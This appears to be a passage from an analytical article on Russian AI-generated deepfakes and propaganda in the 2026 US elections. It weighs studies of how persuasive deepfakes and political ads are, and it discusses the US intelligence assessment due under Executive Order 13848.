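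Close to half of the people who saw a deepfake believed the scandal had happened, but the text and audio versions were about as convincing. The false accusation seems to have mattered more than the technology, which fits the use of simple false subtitles in the Jamie Lee Curtis fake.

This does not mean that half of X's users would believe a Matryoshka clip, because people in an experiment usually watch what the researchers give them, while people on X scroll past most posts and can see who posted a video and how others replied. Believing a scandal also may not change someone's vote. A committed Democrat might believe the worst about a Democratic candidate and still prefer them to the Republican.

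In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether warnings stop deepfakes from influencing viewers. They showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, after some had read a warning that the video was fake. The warnings reduced the video's influence but did not remove it, and even some people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt.

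This result is discouraging for fact-checkers and for officials who think attribution settles the matter. But the experiments were fairly small and did not involve politicians whom participants already had strong views about. They also used confessions, which people tend to find more convincing than accusations by a stranger. The warning would probably work better on a candidate's supporters, who want the accusation to be false.

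Research on political advertising gives a rough idea of how much a short video can change votes. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, tested 49 real campaign ads on about 34,000 people. On average, an ad changed opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

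Alethea counted about 857,000 views for one of the Talarico videos in its first day. Even if each view came from a different person and a third of those people were Texans who went on to vote, a video with the effect of an average ad would have changed only about 2,000 of more than eight million votes. A false accusation of sexual assault could be far more powerful than an ad, but ten times the effect would still mean about 20,000 votes, enough to matter only in a very close race. By the same calculation, Matryoshka's celebrity clips would have changed almost no votes, because bots probably produced most of their views.

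### What AI adds for propagandists

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, PNAS Nexus, 2025) examines DCWeekly, a Russian-linked site posing as an American news outlet. The site belongs to the CopyCop network, which Storm-1516 uses to spread its stories. In September 2023 the site's operators began using an OpenAI language model to rewrite articles from other outlets. The researchers compared the site's output before and after the change.

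After the site began using AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues asked 880 American adults to read articles from before and after the change. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive and credible as the older ones.

The study is valuable because it examines propaganda that Russian operators actually published. But the operators may have changed other things at the same time, and the study doesn't measure how many people would have found the site on their own or how they voted. It also covers written articles rather than videos. Its most relevant finding for the 2026 videos is that AI made the work cheaper, which probably applies to cloned voices too.

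Gordon argues that Russia no longer needs a "troll factory" because AI chatbots can do the work of people posting by hand. That may be true of routine posts, but Storm-1516 still depended on influencers with real followers to spread the Talarico accusation.

Matryoshka's inflated view counts suggest that getting people to watch its videos is now harder than making them. AI helped its operators much more with production than with finding an audience. Being able to make videos more easily may help Storm-1516 more, since it already had a way to reach people and could move from Talarico to Brown and Jackson within about a week.

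### Reinforcing beliefs or changing turnout

Darren Linvill thinks Russian material mostly reinforces existing beliefs, while Lisa Kaplan thinks fakes released late in a campaign aim to affect turnout through anger or fear. These views are compatible because Linvill is describing what propaganda can achieve and Kaplan is describing what its makers want.

More evidence supports Linvill's view. In 2016 the Russian posts mainly reached strong Republicans, who already opposed Hillary Clinton. In 2026 the Talarico accusation spread through accounts that had shared earlier attacks on Democrats, so much of its audience was probably hostile to him already.

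But reinforcement is hard to measure. If someone who already despises Talarico comes to despise him a little more, a survey may record no change. The null result from 2016 is therefore consistent with both Linvill's view and the posts having had no effect.

Kaplan's view depends on who saw the fakes. Anger often makes people more likely to take part in politics, so an accusation that enraged Republicans might have brought more of them to the polls. Matryoshka's celebrity clips instead encouraged disappointed Democrats to stay home, but there is little sign that many Democrats saw them.

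Kaplan also told NPR that she had come to think of Russia as "essentially a dark money PAC", meaning an American political group that pays for ads without revealing its donors. If the comparison holds, research on attack ads is relevant. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) reviewed 111 studies and found no general tendency for negative campaigning to reduce turnout. That is a reason to doubt that the fakes kept many people at home, but not proof, because a fabricated crime is more extreme than most attack ads.

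Kaplan's claim is at least easier to test, because American states record who voted, though not how they voted. If users agreed to take part and X supplied the viewing data, researchers could compare turnout among people who saw a fake with turnout among similar people who did not. Without that data, it is reasonable to accept Kaplan's account of the operators' aims but doubt that they achieved them.

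### The assessment due in December

Executive Order 13848, which Trump signed in September 2018, gives the director of national intelligence 45 days after a federal election to assess whether a foreign government tried to interfere in it. Its definition of interference includes covert attempts to influence voters, so it covers campaigns like Matryoshka's. The order is based on a national emergency that lapses unless the president renews it every year. If the order is still in force, the assessment is due by 18 December 2026.

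The 2020 election was also on 3 November, and the intelligence agencies missed the same deadline. John Ratcliffe, who later became head of the CIA, was director of national intelligence during the delay. The agencies delivered the classified assessment on 7 January 2021 and published a version in March.

The order does not require the agencies to publish anything by the December deadline. The separate law that House Democrats cited in July requires a public assessment, but the agencies have been slow to comply.

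Once the agencies deliver an assessment under the order, the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security have another 45 days to report on any material effect on election infrastructure or on the systems of parties and campaigns. Their report could help settle questions about hacking, but it would not show whether a fake video had changed anyone's mind. In their public assessments of the 2016 and 2020 elections, the intelligence agencies expressly declined to judge whether foreign influence had affected the outcome.

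Democrats will control the committees and their subpoena power when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The intelligence committees could demand the overdue reports and question officials about the missing public warnings. The rules of both chambers also let these committees start a process to publish classified information themselves, though they have rarely used it.

They could also ask the platforms for data. After the 2016 election, Facebook, Twitter and Google gave the Senate intelligence committee records of Russian activity, and outside researchers analysed them for the committee. With similar records from X, an inquiry could count the real people who watched the celebrity clips and the Talarico videos, instead of guessing, and learn roughly where they lived. It might still not learn how those viewers voted.
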